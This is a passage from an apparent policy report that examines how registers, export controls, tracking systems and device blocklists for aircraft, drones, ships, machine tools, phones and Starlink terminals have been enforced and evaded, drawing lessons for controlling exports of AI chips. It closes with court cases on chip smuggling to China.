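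Governments had broken the single-register rule before, on a much smaller scale. In 2010 Panama seized an American-registered aircraft over alleged drug trafficking and gave it to its aviation authority. According to GAO, the authority painted a Panamanian number on the aircraft without asking the United States to cancel the old registration. The authority flew it for about a year, until the aircraft disappeared over the sea in 2011 with a pilot and five passengers on board. Throughout that year, the FAA's register still listed the original American owner, at the address of an agent who refused the FAA's letters.

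The lessors who had lost aircraft in Russia claimed on their insurance, but the insurers disputed what kind of loss it was. A lessor's policy covered "all risks" and, separately, "war risks" such as seizure by a government, often with different insurers for each. The trial opened in London's Commercial Court in October 2024 and took five months. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, the judge, Butcher (2025), ruled on six actions covering 147 aircraft, 16 separate engines and one other piece of equipment, all leased to 18 Russian airlines and insured for more than $4.5 billion.

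Butcher found that Resolution 311, by which the Russian government had detained the aircraft, caused the loss, so the war-risks insurers had to pay. Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment in US$1bn Russian Aircraft insurance litigation* (2025) reports that AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, won more than $1 billion before interest. It had lost over 100 aircraft. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* points to the judge's broad use of the "grip of the peril" doctrine, under which a loss that becomes final after the cover has ended can still be covered if the danger took hold while the cover was in force. Neither sanctions nor settlements prevented a lessor from claiming. Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* reports that the Commercial Court later rejected the war-risks insurers' attempt to appeal. A separate trial over the airlines'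 own policies was due in 2026, though Hausfeld was unsure whether it would go ahead.

The ruling shows that a register can't by itself protect owners from a government that disregards it. The register and the leases were in order, and nobody seriously disputed who owned the aircraft, but the government ignored all this. Insurance protected the owners, but only after three years and a very expensive trial. A register of AI chips would have the same limit in any country whose government wanted to keep the chips.

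### What the registers still achieved

Almost all of these aircraft could still be identified. The A340 that appeared in Tehran as EP-MMH still had serial number 933, ch-aviation could list the 777s' Malagasy marks alongside their serial numbers, and Bermuda's authority prints the Russian marks next to its own. A buyer, insurer or inspector anywhere can therefore find out that one of these aircraft has a disputed past, which should make it hard to sell to anyone who cares about that. Much of this identification depends on people photographing airliners from outside the airport fence, which nobody can do with a chip in a server rack.

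A register that fails to keep out a dishonest owner may still help to punish one if someone investigates, because a false entry can be grounds for seizure or prosecution. In 2014 the FAA registered an aircraft to an American corporation fronting for people with ties to the Sinaloa cartel, a Mexican drug-trafficking group. A law-enforcement agency already knew of the scheme and seized the aircraft soon after the final payment. According to GAO, the government could keep it partly because the registration was fraudulent. The broker who had pledged other people's aircraft was convicted of making a false statement to the FAA, among other offences.

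The penalties for flying without good papers are uneven, and a tainted registration closes a foreign route only if the destination country enforces the rules. Other countries have no duty to accept the certificates of Russia's doubly registered aircraft, so those aircraft face a risk on foreign routes that they do not face on domestic ones. The United States has separately acted against particular aircraft flown to Russia. Mahan Air, the Iranian airline due to receive the five 777s, began flying 777s on domestic routes on 14 December 2025, five months after the jets arrived. According to AeroRoutes' *Mahan Air Begins Boeing 777 Service From Mid-Dec 2025* (2025), it planned to fly a 777 to Dubai within the week.

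In Russia's case, parties that had followed the rules bore much of the cost. The London insurers owe the lessors very large sums, and Bermuda's registry lost most of its revenue.

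## How have limits on where aircraft may fly been enforced and evaded?

The United States restricts where some aircraft may fly by treating a flight into certain countries as an export. Since March 2022 Russian airlines have needed an American licence to fly a Boeing into Russia, but they have flown without one. In the summer of 2025 Aeroflot was still flying its Boeings to Turkey, Egypt, Thailand and the Maldives. DJI, the largest drone maker, instead used software to stop its drones from flying over American airports and prisons, until it replaced the block with a warning in 2025.

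### When a flight counts as an export

An aircraft can count as exported without changing owners. If a Russian airline flies a Boeing 777 from Dubai to Moscow, American rules treat the flight as a reexport of the aircraft. Airlines don't normally apply for a licence for every such trip, because an exception called AVS (for aircraft, vessels and spacecraft) lets an aircraft visit a country temporarily.

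The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges; PJSC Aeroflot* (2025) explains how BIS closed this route to Russian operators. From 24 February 2022, BIS required a licence to send aircraft or aircraft parts to Russia and had a policy of refusing applications. From 2 March, it also withdrew the AVS exception for any aircraft that Russia or a Russian national registers, owns, controls, charters or leases. The rule applies to aircraft made in the United States and to foreign aircraft if more than 25 percent of their content is controlled and of American origin, so it can cover an Airbus. BIS imposed similar controls on Belarus in the same week.

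Whether a flight is legal therefore depends as much on who controls the aircraft as on what the aircraft is. According to Mondaq's *Aviation Finance*, the AVS exception is still available for flights to Russia that meet its conditions. A Turkish airline could legally fly a Boeing from Istanbul to Moscow on the same day that Aeroflot illegally flew an identical one.

The US Treasury's General License J-1 had allowed non-Iranian airlines to fly aircraft to Iran for temporary visits since December 2016. Mondaq's *OFAC Suspends General License J-1 And Grounds Iran's Aviation Sector* reports that the Treasury suspended the licence in September 2026 and sanctioned 27 Iranian airlines. Foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for these airlines now risk sanctions too. This gives the Treasury some leverage over companies that never deal with the United States directly, since most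 of them need a bank that does.

### The list of tail numbers

On 18 March 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a list, compiled from public information, of 100 commercial and private aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of the new rules. Each entry gave the owner or operator, tail number (registration mark), serial number and aircraft type, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. Twelve days later BIS added 73 aircraft and removed 12 (*Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation*, BIS, 2022).

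The list had legal force because of General Prohibition Ten, which bars anyone who knows that the export rules have been broken in connection with an item from selling, storing, financing, transporting or servicing it. A fuel company in Istanbul might have claimed on 17 March not to know about a violation involving a particular Boeing, but could hardly do so once BIS had published the aircraft's tail number. BIS warned that anyone, anywhere in the world, including inside Russia, needed its authorisation to refuel, maintain or repair a listed aircraft or supply spare parts for it. The warning also covered unlisted aircraft if the person knew of a violation.

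The serial numbers soon proved useful when Russia moved aircraft onto its own register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the new marks to the existing entries and corrected three more in its *Updated List as of April 21, 2022* (2022).

A few aircraft did come back. After the first list appeared, several companies reported possible violations of their own to BIS and asked for permission to do things the rules would otherwise forbid. BIS authorised 12 aircraft to leave Russia, seven of which had been flying for Nordwind, three for Azur Air and two for AirBridgeCargo. It authorised two more in April, bringing the total to 14, compared with the 173 aircraft it had listed in March. The owners of those 14 wanted to comply, and the list gave them a reason to do so quickly.

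### Aeroflot keeps flying

BIS can also issue an order denying export privileges to a whole airline, as it did with Aeroflot on 7 April 2022. The order bars Aeroflot from taking part in any transaction involving goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. Nobody else may supply Aeroflot with such items, or install, maintain, repair, modify or test the ones it has. BIS can authorise exceptions for work directly related to flight safety.

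The first order lasted 180 days, and BIS has kept renewing it. A rule change in August 2023 let BIS renew orders for up to a year where violations form a pattern. Aeroflot did not oppose the 2025 renewal. In September 2026 BIS extended the orders against Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air for another year, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *США продлили экспортные ограничения для «Аэрофлота», Utair и Azur Air*.

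In March 2022 BIS claimed that the ban on servicing had left international flights from Russia by listed aircraft "effectively grounded". Its later evidence on Aeroflot suggests that this was too optimistic. The 2025 order lists 24 flights by four Boeings between 25 July and 1 September of that year, and 18 of them crossed a border. BIS traced one of the four, a 777 with the serial number 41690, from Dubai to Moscow on 6 March 2022, four days after the exception ended. It flew to Moscow from Istanbul and Delhi in September 2022, from Bangkok and Shanghai in early 2023 and from Beijing in August 2023. In August 2025 it was carrying the Russian mark RA-73144 and flying to Antalya and Malé.

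Other operators have done the same. American authorities allege that the cargo airline Aviastar-TU flew American-made aircraft to India in 2025, according to NEWS.ru's *США продлили ограничения против российской авиакомпании «Авиастар-ТУ»*. Vesti Kavkaza's *US extends sanctions against Iranian airline Mahan Air* reports that some of the 777s that reached Iran in 2025 now fly to Moscow, Beijing and Muscat.

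These flights show that the controls don't stop every flight, but not how much the controls have reduced traffic. BIS picks its examples to justify a renewal and doesn't count flights that an airline cancelled or never planned. The orders name no destination in the European Union, Britain or North America, but those countries had closed their airspace to Russian airlines anyway.

The frequent trips to Antalya are the most awkward for BIS, because somebody there presumably unloads the aircraft and usually refuels them. Коммерсантъ reports that in December 2022 the United States warned Turkey that people who refuelled or repaired such aircraft could face prison, fines or the loss of export privileges. Nearly three years later the aircraft were still landing there. The legal threat applies worldwide, but it has little effect where the local government doesn't enforce it and the companies involved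 doubt that Washington will prosecute.

Much less is public about parts and maintenance. Flight trackers don't record repairs, and the Aeroflot order covers only flights. Mondaq's *Aviation Finance* describes one prosecution, in which an American court sentenced a Russian national to 70 months in prison in April 2025 for conspiring to export controlled aircraft parts to Russia. The conspiracy suggests that Russian airlines have trouble getting parts legally. But a 777 that still flies to the Maldives after three years of controls is evidently being maintained, whether with smuggled parts, old stock or parts taken from other aircraft.

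### What a broadcast position proves

BIS cites "publicly available flight tracking information" as its source for the flights in its orders, including the order against the airline Rossiya that govinfo published in November 2025. Most of this information comes from ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). An aircraft calculates its position using navigation satellites such as GPS, and its transponder broadcasts that position along with the aircraft's electronic address. Anyone nearby with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal, and tracking websites combine data from thousands of receivers into a map.

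The word "dependent" in the name means that the system relies on the aircraft's own equipment. Receivers on the ground record the position that the aircraft reports, so they record nothing if the crew switches off the transponder. The A340s described earlier vanished from tracking on their way to Iran, but a gap in tracking does not prove that a crew was hiding, because the aircraft may have flown out of range of any receiver.

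Other people can also interfere with an aircraft's satellite positioning. The satellites broadcast from more than 20,000 kilometres away, so their signals are very weak when they arrive, and a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signal, and the aircraft loses its satellite position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a counterfeit, and the aircraft may then broadcast a false position without its crew noticing. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes cockpit maps that shift by miles and terrain alarms that sound at safe altitudes.

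The best figures on lost signals come from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, which collects flight data from more than 300 operators. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the rate of GPS signal loss rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, with a provisional figure of 57.1 for 2025. Not every loss is deliberate, since solar storms and reflected signals can also cause them. The figures exclude spoofing, which produces false positions, because IATA was still developing a way to measure it in this data.

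Pilots' reports distinguish jamming from spoofing, but pilots evidently leave many events unreported. IATA (2025) counted 36,253 reports of GPS interference for January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. The recorded rate of signal loss in those years was at least 50 times higher, though the two figures measure different things. Reports of spoofing have nearly tripled since 2023 and reports of jamming have risen by 67 percent, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Some of that increase may come from crews who have learned to recognise the problem.

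Benoit Figuet, a researcher who runs the tracking site GPSWise, told Hunt that interference affects around 900 flights a day. That is a small share of the world's air traffic, but the interference is concentrated where export investigators most need good data. The hotspots IATA lists include the Black Sea, Turkey, north-western Iranian airspace and the area around Kaliningrad. Armed forces are the main source of deliberate interference, and IATA complains that some states persist with it despite ICAO's requests to stop.

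None of this seriously weakens the case against Aeroflot. A spoofed signal might show an aircraft in the wrong place for half an hour, but it would not create a false record of a whole journey from Moscow to Malé. Passengers, air traffic controllers and the airport would also know whether the aircraft had arrived. The method would be much less reliable for a single unscheduled flight near a conflict zone, particularly if the operator had reason to conceal it.

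### Drones that broadcast who they are

The FAA registers many drones as well as crewed aircraft, but a registration number on a small drone is of little use to someone watching from the ground. The FAA therefore generally requires drones to have Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The agency calls it a "digital license plate". As with a real plate, a police officer who picks up the signal still needs access to the register to find out whose drone it is.

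GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was building a link to give police access to its registration data, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app that would use the link, but neither agency had a plan or timeline for release.

By January 2026 the FAA had built the link and agreed to give Homeland Security's agencies access, though the Justice Department had opted out. At a conference in March, the FAA showed local and state police how to look up a nearby drone's registration. Homeland Security had expected to finish its part of the work by the end of August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

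Remote ID's short range also limits its use. Drone companies told GAO that a local broadcast can't support air traffic management, which needs live data over a network. The FAA expected industry to develop a networked version alongside the broadcast, but a group representing commercial operators saw little willingness to build one. In May 2026 the FAA said that a forthcoming rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight would settle the matter.

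Some drones don't have to broadcast Remote ID. In January 2025 a drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and left a hole of about three by six inches in its wing. The wreckage appeared to be from a DJI Mini 3 or Mini 3 Pro. According to DroneXL (2025), these models need neither registration nor Remote ID if their owners use the small battery and fly them for recreation. Exempting light drones spares hobbyists paperwork, but it can leave investigators without a broadcast or a registration record.

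### DJI turns its no-fly zones into warnings

Geofencing can stop a flight before it breaks a rule. The drone finds its position by satellite and compares it with a stored map, and the software keeps it from flying in a forbidden zone. DJI introduced its system in 2013, though no law required it. In January 2015, after a drone crashed at the White House, DJI blocked flights over Washington, as Time's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington D.C. after White House crash* (2015) reported. Its restricted zones came to include airports, military bases, nuclear power plants and prisons, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. By one estimate that Hunterbrook quotes, DJI has 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market, so one company's software settings affected most hobby pilots.

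On 13 January 2025, DJI began converting these zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" in the United States. The app now alerts pilots that they are near controlled airspace but lets them keep flying.

DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for obeying the law, and that regulators had chosen Remote ID, automated flight approvals and training over compulsory geofencing. It also complained that under its own system, a pilot who got instant approval from the FAA's automated service to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. The delay was worst for emergency services. DJI's airport zones also followed an ICAO standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps, so the software could block a legal flight.

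Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the removal of geofencing a "remarkable shift in drone safety strategy". In posts quoted in The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports*, he argued that substantial evidence showed geofencing had made aviation safer. He said its removal would matter most among pilots who don't know the rules. DJI replied that it had begun similar changes in the European Union in 2024 with no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures. Some critics suspected a political motive, because the announcement came ten days after the US Commerce Department took a first step towards a possible ban on DJI's drones, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. DJI denied any connection.

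Schulman's argument about careless pilots is persuasive, because a block stops someone who has never looked at an airspace map and a warning may not. It is unclear from the available numbers how much difference the blocks made. Dedrone, a company that sells drone-detection systems, counted more than 12,600 drones violating no-fly zones around American events in 2024, according to Commercial UAV News. All of those violations happened while DJI's blocks were still in place, though critics cite the count as a reason to keep geofencing. A block might not have prevented the Los Angeles collision either, since AOPA notes that the firefighting aircraft seems to have stayed outside the restricted area.

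DJI was able to remove the geofencing that blocked its drones from some areas by updating its apps and map data. The FAA confirmed to The Verge that it does not require geofencing, so it had no rule it could use to stop the change. A government that wants such a limit to last would have to require it by law and check that manufacturers keep it switched on.

### Who does the measuring

An aircraft with ADS-B or a drone with Remote ID reports its own position. A geofenced drone's software keeps it out of restricted areas using the position the drone calculates, so a false satellite signal could make the software block a legal flight or allow an illegal one. Radar measures an aircraft's position from outside. A controller's radar can detect an airliner by the radio waves that bounce off it, whatever its transponder reports, so air traffic control can guide pilots whose satellite navigation has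 failed.

Outside observers can also learn from self-reports if they have enough of them. On the evening of 9 November 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation over the Netherlands and nearby countries for about 20 minutes, and seven flights approaching Amsterdam had problems. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* reports that the data analyst John Wiseman used tracking data from those aircraft to estimate where the signal came from. He placed it in the North Sea, between 148 and 204 kilometres north of the island of Texel and at an altitude consistent with a ship, but stressed that he couldn't establish the exact source. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) gives a lower count of about 50 aircraft, from GPSWise. It also reports that six Russian-flagged vessels were in the area, but nobody has shown that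 any of them was responsible.

Timing a chip's replies from a server elsewhere is also an outside measurement, though unlike radar it needs the chip to answer.

In 2022, spoofing around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, and jamming disrupted flights at Denver. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026, found that the FAA still could not detect such attacks as they happened. Tools for continuous monitoring exist, but FAA officials told GAO that budget constraints were a key reason the agency did not have them. For now, the FAA investigates after someone reports a problem.

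## What do ships, machine tools, phones and satellite terminals show?

Large ships keep the same identity number for life, but some tankers that evade sanctions now broadcast the numbers of scrapped ships. Some machine tools lock when someone moves them, yet Russian arms makers have obtained machines from a manufacturer that fits such locks. Mobile networks and the satellite internet service Starlink can simply refuse to serve a device, which is a strong threat because a phone or satellite terminal is of little use without its network.

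### Ships with permanent numbers

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, introduced its ship numbers in 1987. Each number is the letters IMO followed by seven digits, and it stays the same when the ship changes its flag, name or owner. Since 1996 the number has been compulsory for cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and passenger ships of at least 100. Owners must mark it permanently on the hull or superstructure, and again inside the ship. It works like an aircraft's serial number, except that a data company, S&P Global, assigns it, rather than the builder.

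A ship's flag shows which country has registered the ship. Ships broadcast their identity and position over the automatic identification system (AIS). Like ADS-B on aircraft, AIS relies on what the sender reports.

Owners who carry sanctioned oil have long favoured open registers, which are cheap, lightly regulated and make it easy to hide who owns a ship. Under Western pressure, some of these registers have expelled tankers from Russia's "shadow fleet", the ageing ships that export Russian oil in breach of sanctions. Barbados and Palau removed all their sanctioned tankers, and Panama has cut its number by almost two-thirds since May 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026).

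An owner who has lost a real flag can get a certificate from a fake registry. The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), a statement by the International Maritime Organization, describes operators who build convincing websites, forge certificates and pretend to represent a maritime administration. Some of the countries whose names they use have no international ship register. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Міжнародна морська організація нарахувала 529 суден під фальшивими прапорами* reports that the Netherlands found two websites offering certificates from Sint Maarten, a Caribbean territory, and 17 ships falsely flying its flag. Malawi, which is landlocked, found a fake "Malawi Ship Registry" and reported it to Interpol. Windward, a maritime data company, identified 22 fraudulent registries in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False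 Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026).

IMO's ship database marks a vessel as "false flag" once the country whose flag it flies confirms that it did not register the ship. The number of vessels marked this way rose from 470 at the end of 2025 to 587 in November 2026, according to Windward's figures and Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Part of the increase may come from governments reporting more cases. Windward's own count, which depends on what tankers broadcast, has barely changed. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026) gives Windward's count as 285 tankers using fraudulent flags in the last quarter of 2025 and 290 in the first quarter of 2026. The count was 275 in the second quarter. Around 90 percent of these tankers were under Western sanctions.

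False flags have become less common among tankers carrying Russian oil. The Center for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a think tank, found that 113 vessels had used one in the first nine months of 2025. The number using one at any one time peaked at 101 in October 2025 and fell to 45 by the end of June 2026. A ship with a false flag is legally stateless, which gives European countries grounds to detain it, and several had started boarding such ships.

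Many owners responded by moving their ships to a real register, Russia's. CREA counted 107 shadow-fleet ships that had done this since January 2025. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the Russian flag takes away the best legal ground European states had for boarding these ships. So a genuine registration can protect a ship that is evading sanctions, as long as the state that keeps the register approves of the trade.

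### Tankers that use a dead ship's number

A false flag does not change a ship's IMO number, so a careful buyer or insurer can still look the ship up. To avoid this, some operators also use another ship's number. These "zombie" ships broadcast the number, name and call sign of a vessel that is scrapped or inactive. The National (2026) explains that port inspectors, insurers and sanctions-screening systems identify ships mainly by IMO number, so a zombie with a clean number can pass automated checks.

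Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) counted 46 scrapped tankers whose numbers were in active use, up from 19 a year earlier. S&P Global's *Maritime State of Play Report* (2025) describes a search of 30 days of AIS signals that found 573,123 separate radio identities. Only 17 percent matched a vessel in the company's ship database, and many of the rest appeared to be fishing boats and pleasure craft. Forty of the unmatched identities were sending the IMO numbers of 33 ships no longer in service. One copied almost everything about the *Valentine*, including its length and breadth. The real *Valentine* was a very large oil tanker that a yard in Alang, India, broke up in 2018.

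Investigators usually expose a zombie ship by looking at the ship itself. In 2025, Bloomberg identified four in the Venezuelan oil trade by comparing satellite images of them with old photographs of the ships whose identities they had taken. In each case, the two ships looked very different, according to Insurance Journal's *Zombie Ships Are Fast Becoming a Feature of Venezuelan Oil Trade* (2025).

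The Maritime Executive (2026) reported that German police met a similar ship on 10 January 2026, when a tanker displaying the name *Tavian* and a false IMO number entered German waters. According to The Insider, German experts believe it was really the *Tia*, a tanker on the US sanctions list. The police checked its papers and refused to let it continue towards the Baltic. The operator kept the ship, which turned north towards the Norwegian Sea.

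Tankers also broadcast false positions to conceal where they loaded their cargo, according to Ukrinform's *About 17% of world's tankers belong to Russia's shadow fleet*. Satellite images can disprove a false position, since a tanker more than 200 metres long is hard to hide at sea.

IMO has known about fraudulent registration since 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that about 73 vessels were using its flag without permission. IMO has responded mostly by publishing information and giving advice. In new rules for the numbering scheme, IMO (2025) asks flag states to review its database periodically and report inconsistencies. But any owner, operator or shipyard may request a number or an update to a ship's data, and has a month to tell the flag state.

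In April 2026 IMO's Legal Committee approved voluntary guidelines that advise ship registries to verify a ship's IMO number, find out who ultimately owns it and confirm that the previous register has deleted it. LISCR (2026), the company that runs Liberia's register, reports that governments did not fully agree on national sanctions or on how thorough the checks should be. IMO says that no binding international framework governs ship registration. Aviation has had a binding rule against double registration since the Chicago Convention, but Russia broke it.

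A permanent number still helps investigators because it connects a ship's old names, flags and owners. But it cannot prove that the ship an inspector sees is the one the number belongs to. A serial number on an AI server has the same limitation. Any chip register should also keep the numbers of scrapped chips, so that officials notice if one comes back into use.

### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

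Modern machine tools cut metal under computer control, and the most precise ones can make weapons parts. A manufacturer may sell one to a respectable factory and later find that the factory has resold it. To prevent this, some manufacturers fit a relocation sensor, which detects when the machine is moved.

Mazak, the American arm of the Japanese manufacturer Yamazaki Mazak, announced that it had begun putting these sensors in all its new machines. Moving a machine trips the sensor, and the machine won't restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. The company wanted to stop resales to countries and businesses that American and Japanese export laws bar from buying its machines. Another manufacturer had used the same idea since 2001 on machines for Asian countries and made it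 standard in April 2007, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*.

The lock responds when a machine is disturbed, wherever the machine is going. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that strong vibration can also stop a machine. A factory that moves a machine across the hall may therefore need a code to unlock it, as may a dealer who has sent one to Tehran. The maker does the export check by asking where the machine is now, and the check works only if the maker can tell whether the answer is true.

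DMG MORI, another large manufacturer, uses GPS-based devices. These can at least supply a position, although IAPS warns that satellite signals may be unreliable indoors. The company is particularly concerned about unauthorised sales and about what happens after a customer goes bankrupt, when the customer can hardly keep its promise not to resell.

These locks make honest buyers depend on the manufacturer to restart their own factories. Mazak's president, Brian Papke, accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy a machine with a sensor.

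A maker can lose control of its machines even when it has an export policy and a lock, as DMG MORI did in Russia. The company had a factory in Ulyanovsk and announced in March 2022 that it was leaving the country. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention found that two DMG MORI computer-controlled machines reached Promtech-Dubna that July. The United States and the EU had sanctioned Promtech-Dubna because of its contracts with military enterprises. The agency also named a local service company that worked with the Russian arms industry and was linked to the wife of the head of DMG MORI's Russian subsidiary. The service company had opened a branch at the factory's address in summer 2022.

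In reply to the allegations, DMG MORI said it had stopped production in Ulyanovsk and moved all but three of the plant's employees to another company. It condemned the sales inside Russia and said its management had neither ordered nor known about them. The Russian state then took control of the plant, and the manufacturer acknowledged in its annual report in early 2024 that it could no longer control the subsidiary, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A database run by Ukrainian military intelligence lists DMG MORI machines among the foreign equipment that Russia uses to make weapons.

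None of this proves that anyone defeated a relocation lock. The machines from Ulyanovsk did not have to cross a border to reach a Russian arms maker, and others may have arrived before the war. Some may have had no sensor, since DMG MORI wrote in the same reply that it was "expanding the installation" of them. But a lock that needs a code from the manufacturer is weak if the manufacturer no longer controls the people who can supply it. Proposals to disable AI chips remotely raise the same problem, because somebody has to hold the keys in every country where the chips are serviced.

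### Phones that a network can refuse

Every mobile phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number meant to be unique to that handset. When the phone tries to join a network, it sends its encrypted IMEI. The network checks the number against a blocklist in a Central Equipment Identity Register and refuses the connection if someone has reported the phone stolen. IAPS gives this as a familiar example of remote attestation, in which a device proves something about itself to a distant party.

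That description is too generous, because encryption keeps outsiders from reading the number on its way to the network but does not show that the number belongs to the handset. If a thief can replace a stolen phone's IMEI with one that nobody has reported, the phone will pass the check, much as a tanker with a clean IMO number does. If the new IMEI was copied from another phone and someone later reports it stolen, the network will block both handsets, including the honest owner's.

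A stolen phone would keep some value even with a perfect IMEI, because it could still use Wi-Fi or be taken to a country whose networks do not check the same blocklist. The number of handsets on a blocklist is therefore a poor measure of how much theft the list prevents.

Owners of stolen phones want to report them, but diverted AI chips often have no such owner, because the seller and the buyer may both have wanted the deal. A blocklist for chips would therefore stay nearly empty unless inspections or location checks supplied the entries. It would also work only if the listed chips needed some service that the keeper of the list could refuse.

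### Starlink terminals on both sides of a front line

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, connects users through a small dish called a terminal. SpaceX uses software to block the service inside Russia, but according to Euromaidan Press (2026), terminals started working as soon as they approached the Ukrainian border. TechSpot (2026) reports that Russian forces obtained thousands of terminals on the black market in Central Asia and used them to coordinate units along the front.

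The country rule worked as designed but did not keep Russian forces off Starlink. SpaceX could not switch off the service around the front because Ukrainian troops relied on it in the same places (The Washington Times (2026)), and a terminal's location did not show which side it belonged to.

The problem became urgent when Russian forces fitted satellite terminals to drones, which let operators steer them in real time and resist Ukrainian jamming. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) links Russia's intensified attacks on Ukrainian supply lines in January 2026 mainly to the large-scale fitting of terminals to drones. According to The Insider, an attack on a passenger train then gave Ukraine its formal reason for a campaign against the practice.

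By 31 January a first measure had blocked the signal to terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. It was quick to introduce but crude, because the speed limit applied to Russian and Ukrainian drones alike. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals. Civilians could register with one free visit to a public service centre, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*. Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the registrations were held in DELTA, a military platform, and Diia, the government's app for public services.

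SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. The Institute for the Study of War dates the block to 1 February, perhaps because it counts from when the speed limit began. OSW reports that the cut-off contributed to worse communication between Russian units. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian forces were attacking less in some areas (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)).

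Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, and links this to Russian forces' loss of Starlink. The link is plausible, but Ukrainian officials did not comment on the figure, and most of those describing the benefits had a stake in them. OSW was still reporting Russian advances in Kostiantynivka and around Kupiansk in the week of the cut-off. Kolomychenko argues that Russian forces can replace Starlink, so the effect may fade.

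Registered users were supposed to keep their service, but the cut-off came only three days after Fedorov's announcement. A Ukrainian volunteer who had not registered in time would have lost the connection just as a Russian unit did. It is unclear how many people this affected. The list also has another obvious weakness, because someone entitled to register a terminal could give it to someone who is not.

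Even so, the approved list achieved in days what the country rule had not. It worked because SpaceX could check a terminal's identity as well as its location, and because a terminal needs SpaceX's satellites to work. An AI chip can train a model without any connection to its manufacturer, so leaving it off an approved list would stop it only if the chip itself, or a service it needed, enforced the list.

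| Item | What identifies it | Who can refuse it service | How people got round the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | IMO number on the hull and in radio broadcasts | Ports, insurers, fuel suppliers and flag states | False flags, scrapped ships' numbers and false positions |
| Machine tool | The maker's records; the sensor detects only a disturbance or a move | The maker, by withholding the restart code | Sales within Russia outside the maker's control, with no proof that anyone broke a lock |
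| Phone | IMEI number | Mobile networks | In principle, by replacing a blocked number with an unlisted one |
| Starlink terminal | Its entry on Ukraine's approved list | SpaceX | Before the list, by smuggling terminals to places where Ukrainian forces also needed the service |

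## How do advanced chips leave the places they were sold to?

In the main smuggling cases that have reached court, the chips disappeared before anyone installed them in a data centre. A company in Southeast Asia or the United States bought servers or chips in its own name, and the smugglers then sent them towards China under false labels or in plain boxes. Other Chinese companies have not needed to smuggle chips, because they can rent chips that stay abroad.

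### Routes out of the supply chain

Smugglers can buy chips through a shell company. In 2025, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, in what prosecutors called the first conviction of its kind. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), prosecutors said his company, Hao Global, bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Hao Global had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in wire transfers that prosecutors linked to China.

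The shell company can also be in a third country, which makes the purchase look like an ordinary export. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026) describes charges against three men who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and ship them to China through Thailand. American rules at the time required no licence to send Nvidia's AI chips to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. BIS may well, therefore, have received no licence application naming the final user.

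Relabelling often goes with resale. Prosecutors said Hsu's shipping papers described the chips as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". A broker in a third country can also mislabel chips when shipping them onward, even if the papers for the first leg were accurate.

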